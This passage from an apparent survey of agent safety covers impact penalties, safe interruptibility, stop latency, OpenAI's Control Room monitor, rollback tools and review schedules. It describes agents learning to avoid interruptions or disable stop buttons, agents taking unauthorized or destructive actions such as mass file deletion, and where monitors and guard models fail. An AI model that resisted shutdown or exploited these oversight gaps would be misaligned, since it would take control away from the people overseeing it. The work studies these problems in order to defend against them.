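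*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a similar case from earlier work by Krakovna and others. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and simulations of later effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. If opening and closing the door counted as one action, the agent would have a reason to close it. Merging steps can therefore make an agent safer when the later steps prevent harm that the earlier ones would cause.

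In a later comment, TurnTrout reported a new way to calculate long-term penalties that seemed to give the same result however an action is divided into steps. It would also keep finer actions from being able to "arbitrarily drive up the penalty". TurnTrout described this as a tentative belief and did not settle whether a penalty needs to be independent of how actions are divided.

### A jump and its landing

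Some actions are safe only if the agent finishes them. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump. AUP estimates the jump's later effects by simulating the jump followed by inaction, so the simulated agent does not try to land. If the numbers are the same as in the freezer example, attainable utility is 1.0 on the ground, 0.2 after a jump without a landing and 1.0 after a proper landing. The agent then receives a total penalty of 1.6 for a harmless movement, or no penalty if the jump and the landing count as one action.

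Whether the smaller penalty is better depends on how likely the agent is to finish. If there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off in midair, the expected loss is only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But a penalty of zero is still too low, and much too low for an agent that people often interrupt. Turner wanted the measure to discourage plans that would do great harm if the agent stopped partway, but also asked whether there was a way to allow plans that begin dangerously but end harmlessly.

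Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would really do next, for instance by using its current policy. This would help with the jump itself, because the simulated agent would land. But it could make the total penalty depend more on step size. Suppose that the agent's side of each comparison follows the plan to its end, while the baseline side stops at once. Each action would then cost |W_n − W_(k−1)|, which is the effect of everything still to come. If a plan lowers attainable utility from 1.0 to 0.9 in ten equal steps, the agent pays

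0.10 + 0.09 + … + 0.01 = 0.55

When the same loss is split into 1,000 equal steps, the total penalty is about 50. This figure follows from one reading of the suggestion, which Lindner and colleagues leave for future work.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If doing nothing leads to a crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Unless the baseline is simulated for more than one step, the step length determines whether it includes the crash. At 30 meters per second, a car with no one steering travels 3 meters in a tenth of a second and probably stays on the road. In a five-second step, it travels 150 meters and probably crashes.

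### How small errors add up

In Turner's version, splitting a plan never lowers the total penalty, but the total can become far too high. Agents have to estimate attainable utility, and AUP takes the absolute value of every estimated change, so overestimates and underestimates both add to the penalty for a harmless action.

Suppose a plan changes nothing, but the estimated change at each step is off by 0.01 in one direction or the other. The errors would mostly cancel if they were added with their signs, but a penalty that adds their absolute values grows with every step. It would total 0.1 over 10 steps and 10 over 1,000 steps.

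Now suppose that another plan really does lower attainable utility by 0.1, spread evenly over its steps. If the real change at a step is x and errors of +0.01 and −0.01 are equally likely, the average penalty at that step is

(|x + 0.01| + |x − 0.01|) / 2

This equals the larger of |x| and 0.01. The errors cancel on average when the real change is larger than the error, and the result depends only on the error when the change is smaller.

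| Steps in the plan | Average penalty, harmless plan | Average penalty, plan that loses 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

The harmful plan's penalty is ten times the harmless plan's with one step, but the two penalties are equal on average with ten or more steps. Lowering λ would lead the agent to act again, but it would reduce both penalties equally, so they still wouldn't distinguish the harmful plan from the harmless one.

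The calculation assumes that errors stay the same size when steps get shorter and are unrelated between steps. This may be too pessimistic, because if the same model estimates the results of acting and of waiting, it may make similar mistakes about both, and these would cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Counting only losses would halve the penalty for the harmless plan, but the total would still grow with the number of steps.

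Perfect estimates would not solve the problem in a chaotic world, where even a small movement can change the weather weeks later. Lindner and colleagues expect that an agent in such a world would either do nothing or, if λ is small, have too little reason to avoid real harm. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action. Much of the unpredictable variation would then be the same in both cases.

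### Impact measures for language-model agents

Most evidence on these penalties comes from grid worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that the penalties are hard to apply to advanced agents because they require information about the full state of the environment. To calculate relative reachability for the disk clean-up, for example, an agent would need to know which future states of the server depend on each file.

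A language model could try to write the necessary world model itself. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models do this for nine simple games, with three attempts per game. Of the 135 world models, 134 passed a check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of these exactly matched the reference version. The researchers had turned off the language models' reasoning, so the results may understate what such models can do. An inexact match isn't always a mistake, since one world model may treat as two states what another treats as one, but an impact penalty can depend on that choice.

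The penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does not need a world model. It resembles AUP, but replaces attainable utilities with scores from weaker language models. Overman and Bayati tested it on a coding agent that sometimes had secret instructions to plant a security flaw, and on an agent playing text-based games with moral choices. In both tests, the rate of violations stayed close to the limit they had chosen, although the coding agent solved fewer problems than without the penalty.

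In the coding test, a complete patch counted as one action, even though the agent might have spent a dozen turns reading files, editing code and running tests. If the agent had damaged something and then repaired it, the patch might not have shown the damage. Scoring every turn could reveal such damage but would give the weaker models more chances to make errors. Overman and Bayati show that larger scoring errors can require a more cautious setting. They did not compare scores for whole patches with scores for individual turns.

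Researchers can also measure side effects directly. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 language models carried out 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent did something the user had not authorized, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% for tasks with ambiguous instructions. Because this measure counts affected runs, dividing the same work into more tool calls wouldn't change it, but a run with one misdirected email counts the same as a run with a hundred.

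## Stopping an agent partway and undoing its work

Designers use impact penalties to keep an agent from choosing harmful actions. When that fails, somebody has to stop the agent and repair what it has done. The agent may have learned to avoid interruptions, or it may keep working for some time after the order to stop. It may also stop at a point where half-finished work does more harm than finished work. These problems need different solutions. For example, the agent with the full disk has no reason to resist a stop, but if its software waits for the running script to end, it will stop only after the last deletion.

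### Agents that learn to avoid interruptions

A learning agent treats interruptions as part of its task unless its designers prevent this. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for going out. Going out therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. Another agent might learn to disable its stop button.

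In Orseau and Armstrong's solution, an interruption temporarily changes the agent's own behavior. When somebody presses the button, the agent follows an interruption policy, π^INT, which might stop all movement or back away from a cliff. I(s) is 1 if the agent should be interrupted in state s and 0 if not, and θ is the probability that it complies. The interruption operator turns an ordinary policy π into

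INT^θ(π)(a|s) = θI(s) · π^INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) · π(a|s)

With θ = 0.9, once somebody presses the agent's button, it follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and otherwise carries on as usual. Orseau and Armstrong note that the scheme resembles an option. However, a person or an automatic rule starts it, not the agent.

It may seem odd to let an agent ignore its stop button at all. But if it always complied in a certain situation, it would never learn what its other actions lead to there. θ therefore starts below 1 and rises toward it. One schedule that the proofs allow is

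θ = 1 − c′/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s and c′ is a constant of at most 1. With c′ = 1, the agent complies 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. Another schedule, 1 − c′/log t, depends on the total number of steps t and reaches only about 93% after a million steps. Both schedules count steps or visits, so designers who change the step length would have to rescale them.

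An agent is safely interruptible if, for every rule that triggers interruptions and every interruption policy, some schedule with θ rising to 1 lets it learn to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward

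r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′. A similar method called Sarsa moves its estimate toward

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. If an interruption forces a poor action in s′, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the action that led there. Q-learning always uses the best action available in s′, so the forced action makes no difference.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with an agent that can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to another and earn 1 per step. With γ = 0.5, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and moving is worth 2. But the agent can be interrupted only in the place it moves to, and an interruption forces an action that earns 0. If θ is at least 0.5, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay where it can't be interrupted. Q-learning still learns to move. A small change to Sarsa's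 update fixes this by drawing a′ from the agent's normal policy instead of using the forced action.

These proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true if it can delete the only copy of a file. For worlds with permanent mistakes, Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result about average performance, and only for an idealized agent in deterministic environments. They leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers often use to train language-model agents, can easily be made safely interruptible.

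### An off-switch and two cars

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of whether agents avoid interruptions. An agent has to walk through a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses one point per step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption beforehand by taking a slightly longer route and stepping on a button.

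If we ignore the few steps of walking, an agent that leaves the button alone averages about (50 − 100)/2 = −25 points, while one that presses it gets nearly 50. Leike and colleagues also gave each test a safety score that the agent could not observe. They tested two standard deep-learning agents on four such problems, where the reward leaves out something the designers want, and neither agent did well on safety.

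The test's outcome also depends heavily on how the stop works. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee requires the interruption to replace the agent's action. If the environment holds the agent in place instead, even a Q-learning agent learns that it often gets stuck in the corridor, so it has the same reason to press the button.

Agents can also learn from interruptions to other agents. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for passing, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for following too closely. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, and Adam becomes afraid to brake even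 on a snowy road, although his brake still works.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a definition for groups of agents. It requires that agents keep exploring and that interruptions don't affect what an agent learns from a given state and set of actions. Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet this condition with an update such as Q-learning's. Agents that observe only their own actions can fail even in very simple games, because they learn how the others behave when interrupted. If the agents can detect interruptions, removing certain observations from their training data solves the problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues also consider the slow schedules for θ a precaution against an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to be usable in practice.

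### When a stop cuts an option short

The guarantee for Q-learning assumes that an interruption replaces a whole action, so it does not cover interruptions partway through an option or a script. The derivation below comes from the update rule, and no published experiment appears to test it.

An agent starts option o in state s, and somebody stops it j steps later in state x, when it has collected discounted reward R. The learner then has to decide what to infer from this run about the option's value.

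| Treatment of the stopped run | New target for Q(s, o) | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Count the stop as the option's result | R + γ^j × value after the stop | Too low if the stop costs reward |
| Count x as a normal ending | R + γ^j V(x) | Too high if another option is better in x |
| Discard the run | None | Depends on which runs people stop |
| Use the value of continuing | R + γ^j Q(x, o) | None, if Q(x, o) is correct |

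Suppose the warehouse robot carries boxes using a single option, with no discounting, and rain cuts half its trips short. If the robot counts the stop as the option's result, a trip is worth 0.5 and the robot stays indoors, even though it uses Q-learning. If it instead uses the value of continuing from the halfway point, a trip is worth 1 and it goes out.

Discarding the stopped trips also gives the right answer here, because rain is unrelated to how well the robot is doing. But people often stop an agent because something is going wrong. If one trip in five would end in a dropped box, and people stop exactly those trips, discarding them makes carrying look worth 1 instead of 0.8. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that removing interrupted runs can bias what the agent learns.

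Using the value of continuing avoids this bias, but the agent has to finish some trips that people wanted to stop in order to learn that value. This is acceptable if the worst outcome is a dropped box, but not if it is an injury. Another difficulty for language-model agents is that a critic that scores only complete turns gives no estimate of what the rest of a half-finished script was worth.

### How long an agent keeps going

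An agent that never resists a stop order may still be slow to stop. Suppose its software checks for the order only between decision steps. If every step takes D seconds and the order arrives at a random moment, the agent continues for D/2 seconds on average and D seconds at most.

When steps differ in length, the order is more likely to arrive during a long one, because long steps take up more of the time. If T is the total time, the order arrives during step i with probability D_i/T and then waits D_i/2 on average. The mean wait is therefore

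Σ (D_i/T) · (D_i/2) = E[D²] / (2E[D])

If an agent makes nine 1-second calls and one 100-second call, a stop order will arrive during the long call about 92% of the time. The mean wait for the current call to finish is (9 + 10,000)/(2 × 109), or about 46 seconds, not the five or six seconds a user might expect from the average step of 10.9 seconds. Shortening the short calls hardly helps.

| Change to the agent's calls | Mean wait | Longest wait |
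|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Split each 1-second call into ten | 45.9 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Split the 100-second call into ten | 4.6 seconds | 10 seconds |

People press stop when they notice a problem, not at random times. That may be soon after a long call starts to cause the problem, so the remaining wait could be close to the full 100 seconds. Reporting the longest call an agent can make would be more useful than reporting its average step length, which hides this risk.

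The software can also check for a stop order inside a decision step. If the script that clears the disk makes 1,001 tool calls in ten seconds, the software can block the next call after the order arrives. This cuts the average wait after a stop order from five seconds to about five milliseconds. A single shell command has no gaps between tool calls, so the software would have to kill the running program. The software may not be able to cancel a request that has already reached another company's server.

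### OpenAI's 35-second limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping models in the company's research. A model's output must end within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause its job. The system covers research workloads such as training, evaluation and data processing, not customers' agents.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room works. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they can raise an alert or pause the job themselves, which saves the time a person would need to react. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the next time the job asks for model output, the software refuses the request. The stop is delayed because a cache stores earlier permissions for a short time, but OpenAI wants to make it immediate.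 If Control Room fails, or somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for model output from such jobs until Control Room is working again.

A 35-second limit may be adequate for a model that writes text, but a script deleting about 470 files per second, the rate in the reported Claude Code incident, would delete some 16,000 more files in that time.

Refusing further output also doesn't end a script the model has already started. A script with 100 seconds left could keep changing files after the model has stopped, unless some other control ends it. Containment limits the damage in this case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes, the isolated environments where the company runs its research models.

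### Safe places to stop

When an agent should stop depends on what it is doing. An agent that is deleting the wrong files should stop at once, because every further deletion adds to the loss, but a robot that has unplugged a vaccine freezer to reset it should plug it back in before stopping. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, allows for this. It requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, without setting a time limit.

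Suppose a script is moving customer records to a new database. Sorting out a half-finished move would take two hours, and repairing a finished move that turned out to be wrong would take 20. If the chance that the move is wrong is p, letting it finish means an average of 20p hours of repair work, compared with two hours for stopping now. Finishing is better only if p is below 10%, and somebody who presses stop probably thinks the chance is higher. Returning to the starting point would be better still, if the script allows it.

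The order of operations also affects how safely people can stop the script. If the script deletes each record from the old database before writing it to the new one, stopping it between the two operations loses that record. If it copies everything, checks the copy and only then deletes the originals, people can stop it at almost any time without losing data.

Safe interruptibility gives an agent no reason to choose the safer order of steps, because a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it. An agent that expected interruptions might prepare for them, but it might also try to prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong recognize a version of this problem. If operators shut a robot down at two o'clock every night, they want it to accept the shutdown but also to leave its work in a good state beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution.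 For now, building the right order into the tools seems safer than relying on the agent to choose it.

### Holding changes back until someone has checked them

Software can make many large steps safe to stop by delaying the commit point. Databases have long done this with transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all. Chen and colleagues' Cordon system applies the idea to an agent's whole task, which may include several turns and many tool calls.

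When the agent writes or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a separate working version. The agent sees the change when it next reads the file, but the real files stay as they were. Cordon holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox. At the end, it checks the changes, the messages and the information they depend on together. It then either applies the changes and releases the messages, or discards everything.

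This also lets safeguards check what a command has done before deciding whether to keep its changes. In one of Chen and colleagues' 45 test workflows, a clean-up command deletes many files in a folder where the agent has permission to work. An ordinary sandbox would let the command run because it stays within that folder. Cordon counts the deletions after the command has run on the working version and discards them because they exceed the number its policy allows.

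Chen and colleagues tested recovery in 15 trials covering five scripted failures. They compared Cordon with Git, a widely used program that keeps earlier versions of files.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median leftover changes | Trials in which work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.2 milliseconds | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11.0 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.7 milliseconds | 0 | 12 of 15 |

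Git's restore command left new, untracked files in place. Adding a clean-up command removed them but didn't restore the original file permissions. Cordon is faster here because it does most of the work in advance, while preparing the separate version.

The extra protection makes tasks moderately slower. On the 45 risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it, including the time spent waiting for a reviewer who approved every request. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, scoring 90.0% and 87.5% on one set and 100% either way on the other.

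Cordon can restore only changes that pass through it. Unsupported tools may change something it can't observe, so it blocks them or records that they fall outside its protection. If Cordon itself crashes while a command is running, it may be unable to determine how far the command got, and a person has to review the transaction.

Storage is another limit, especially for the disk clean-up. Cordon runs commands on a copy of the working folder, and a full server may not have room to copy 20 GB of log files. Any system that can restore deleted files has to keep their contents somewhere, so the agent can free the space only by making the deletion final or by moving the files to another machine first.

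Cordon's outbox can hold an email until the check is complete, but sending the email can't be undone. In some tasks, the agent also has to send an email before the task is finished. For example, it may need to ask a supplier for a price before it can prepare an order. Designers would then have to divide the task into two transactions and check the email by itself.

### Checking for an inverse before acting

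An alternative is to let changes take effect immediately, but only if the agent can reverse them. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard that checks whether it can. A person first writes down, for every tool, which other tool undoes it and under what conditions. Before each tool call that changes something, POLAR searches these rules for a sequence of actions that would reverse the call.

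Each step in the sequence gets a score φ between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, and one that leaves some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less. Steps that use something up for good or affect the outside world score 0. The whole sequence scores as low as its weakest step:

φ(u₁, …, u_n) = min φ(u_i)

POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

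A plan's score is the minimum of its steps' scores, so adding steps doesn't by itself lower it. Ten steps that each score 0.9 get the same 0.9 as a single step. The scores aren't probabilities, but if each reversal had a 90% chance of working, all ten would work only about 35% of the time. A safeguard for large steps should probably account for how many things can fail, as the option shield in Ascari and colleagues' work does by multiplying probabilities.

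Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. Six mostly small models each did 150 runs per company. Task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The largest gains were for weaker models on airline tasks, and the largest losses were for stronger models and on retail tasks.

| Model and company | Reward without POLAR | Reward with POLAR |
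|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B, airline | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, airline | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B, retail | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The retail losses may have occurred because POLAR blocked irreversible actions that were legitimate. It stopped gpt-oss-120B from returning delivered items 150 times because a return affects the outside world, but customers may have been entitled to those returns.

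The search for an inverse may not be what helped on airline tasks. Kang and colleagues also ran a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. Their airline rules contained none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It still raised the reward of Qwen3 8B by 0.087, about as much as the full system did in the same tests (0.080). The tests measured whether the agent completed its task correctly, not how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR also never carried out the reversals to see whether they worked.

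### Five classes of reversibility

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a common scale for how far people or agents can reverse an action. They rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software.

| Class | What it takes to recover | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | 333 | Act |
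| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state | 31 | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A further action makes up for it at a limited, known cost | 18 | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | 115 | Never act without approval |

An action counts as R1 only if the full earlier state was recorded, the agent has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. A tool that the system doesn't recognize is also R4 unless a trusted description of it supports a lower rating.

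A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it. Overwriting a private file may be R1 if the software saves a copy first. If saving the copy fails, the action goes back to its original class.

The most serious effect of a call determines its class, so combining operations can make an agent ask for approval more often than necessary. If a script changes 999 private files that it has backed up and then sends one email, the whole script is R4. With separate calls, the agent could change the files without approval and ask only about the email. Classifying a script also requires knowing what it will do, and Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that their system can reliably classify arbitrary code. A script may therefore be rated R4 only because its effects are unknown.

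The ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, and rated 148. Only 75 of these matched the original class, and 67 were higher. Many disagreements resulted from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might notice a change.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied the scale to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained attacks, which were hidden instructions meant to misdirect the agent. Once the agent has read something, one version of the safeguard requires approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. This version would have paused all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could link to a particular action. A simpler rule, which only separates actions that read from those that write, would have paused 18.

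All 11 additional cases depend on treating a request for a web page as a possible leak. The safeguard would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simpler rule. These figures come from replaying old records, so they don't show what the agents or their users would have done after a pause.

### When undoing causes new damage

Successfully undoing an agent's edit can still destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second person edit another paragraph, and then restored the original file. This removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A more careful method compared the saved original with both later versions, then removed the agent's edit and kept the other one. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

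In tests on a database and a version control system, attempts to undo an agent's work removed other people's work. In one test, an agent created a database table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's work also deleted the row. In another, a colleague saved a new version in Git after the agent had saved one. Git's usual command for undoing the latest version then removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place.

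Even closing a browser tab could not always be undone. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in the tested versions of Chrome and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored unsaved text from a richer editor.

The risk of overwriting later work grows with time, so a slow stop also makes it harder to undo what the agent did. As an illustration, suppose that colleagues edit a shared file about once an hour, at random times. If somebody restores the old version t hours after the agent's change, the chance of erasing a colleague's edit is

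1 − e^(−t)

This is about 1% after 35 seconds, 63% after an hour and more than 99.9% after an eight-hour working day.

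## How often people and guard models review an agent

Stopping an agent or undoing its work helps only after a person or a guard model has detected a mistake. A guard model is a separate AI model that judges what the agent does. People and guard models can check every step, selected steps or only the finished task. The review interval is the number of operations, or the amount of time, between two checks.

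A person supervising the agent with the full disk would need nearly three hours to approve 1,000 deletions at ten seconds each. Reviewing the finished clean-up might take a minute, but by then the only copy of last year's accounts would be gone. The person could instead approve the 30-day rule before the agent starts, or have the software ask only about files that have no backup. Some products already ask people to review larger units of work. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and again when it submits the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

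### A simple review schedule

A short calculation shows why the best interval often lies between the extremes. It is illustrative, and the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a reviewer checks the work after every k operations, and each review costs c minutes. Each operation goes wrong with probability p. A mistake does h minutes of damage during that operation and each later one, until the next review finds it. If the mistake happens at the start of a stretch, it affects k operations, and if it happens at the end, it affects one, so the average is (k + 1)/2. The total cost per operation is

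c/k + ph(k + 1)/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when

k = √(2c/(ph))

With c = 1 minute, p = 0.01 and h = 2 minutes, the best interval is 10 operations.

| Operations between reviews (k) | Review cost per operation, in minutes | Expected damage per operation, in minutes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
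| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The interval between reviews doesn't have to be exact. Halving or doubling the best interval raises the cost by about a quarter, but checking every operation, or only every hundredth, raises it to about five times the minimum. As agents improve, review work falls more slowly than the mistake rate. If mistakes become 100 times rarer, the best interval grows only tenfold, so reviewers still do a tenth of the work they did before.

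The formula suits an agent that makes a separate decision for each operation. In a script, one wrong rule can cause a thousand mistakes, and someone who reads the script before it runs might catch them all at once. If nobody reads it first, and the software can't check individual calls while the script runs, the review interval is at least as long as the script.

Engineers have long used calculations of this kind to schedule inspections of railway tracks, drains and factories. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025) adapted the approach to AI agents. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip and filing invoices. People typically checked the result, searched the agent's history from the beginning for the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant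 said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks of an agent's work to minimize the expected total time, and tested it with 48 people. Compared with a single check at the end, intermediate checks cut the time per task by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. This supports checking more often than once at the end but less often than at every step, at least for mistakes that people can repair by redoing the work. However, the experiment did not compare intermediate checks with checks at every step.

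### Damage that a later review can't repair

Now suppose that one operation in 10,000 destroys something that would take 100 hours to replace. This adds an average of 0.6 minutes per operation, nearly three times the figure for the best schedule above. Reviewing more often doesn't prevent this loss, because each review comes after the damage. The formula still gives an interval of 10, because adding the same amount to every row of the table doesn't change which row is lowest.

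Only a check before the operation can prevent this loss. Checking every operation would take a minute per operation, more than the 0.6 minutes it could save. But if only one operation in a hundred is dangerous, and software can pick those out, checking only them takes an average of 0.01 minutes per operation.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare enough to review individually. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify about a million tool calls made by its customers' agents, and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible. But irreversible actions are hard to identify correctly. The command that deleted PocketOS's database looked much like any other request to the hosting company.

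The software also has to enforce the reviewer's answer. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that companies often handle approvals in a separate system, so the program that runs the agent can't ensure that every route to an irreversible action requires approval. The program's log may also preserve the decision without the evidence the reviewer saw. The paper proposes recording the decision within the workflow and enforcing it just before the irreversible call.

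### Reviewers who lose concentration

The schedule above assumes that every review catches every mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains why this is unrealistic. For each approval request, users have to judge the action as an expert would, follow a plan with many steps, and remember what the agent has already done. After many requests, they stop paying close attention.

To see how this changes the best interval, suppose a reviewer can concentrate enough for one thorough review every 20 operations. Reviews at least 20 operations apart catch every mistake. If reviews come every k operations, with k less than 20, each has a k/20 chance of catching a given mistake, and a missed mistake continues until a later review finds it. The other numbers stay the same.

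| Operations between reviews (k) | Chance of catching a mistake | Operations a mistake affects, on average | Total cost per operation, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 25% | 18 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 50% | 15.5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 100% | 10.5 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 100% | 20.5 | 0.44 |

The best interval is now 20 operations instead of 10. A reviewer who checks every operation works much harder, and mistakes last nearly twice as long. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, finds a similar pattern in a model of a reviewer who tires. Past a certain point, sending more actions to a person makes the agent less safe. This result also comes from modeling, and Turan presents it as a reason to run a study with people.

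### A person watching every frame

An early experiment shows how much human time constant supervision can take. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch every frame while an agent learned to play an Atari game. The game ran slowly enough for the person to block any action that would lead to a "catastrophe", such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking.

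The network prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. An earlier version of the Road Runner network worked well for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a way of dying that earned extra points and was unlike anything in the network's training data. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data and retrained the network, which then let through about a twentieth as many deaths.

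They also calculated how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

Building a guard can take longer for a careful agent than for a reckless one, because a careful agent causes fewer catastrophes for the guard to learn from. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and the network needed 120 examples of catastrophes. When one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, collecting the examples took about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, they occurred only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 would have taken 110 days.

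Supervision also could not simply end once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes. In a comparison, Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking catastrophes and instead gave the agent a large penalty for each one, but it still caused them occasionally. In Pong, the evidence suggested that the agent forgot how bad catastrophes were once it had mostly stopped causing them.

### What people approve in practice

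Until recently, Claude Code asked most users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users turned this off more often as they gained experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, so it can include many decision steps. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026.

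Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who have turned off approvals can stop the agent only by interrupting it, and experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. In 32% of interruptions, the most common case, users corrected the agent or gave it missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show how many mistakes users missed.

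Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. This could mean that nearly all the commands were harmless, so Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, which has a guard model approve or block actions, stopped 89% of the same commands.

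The guard model blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the guard model allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the guard model alone. A tired person approving every command would therefore have added very little as a second safeguard.

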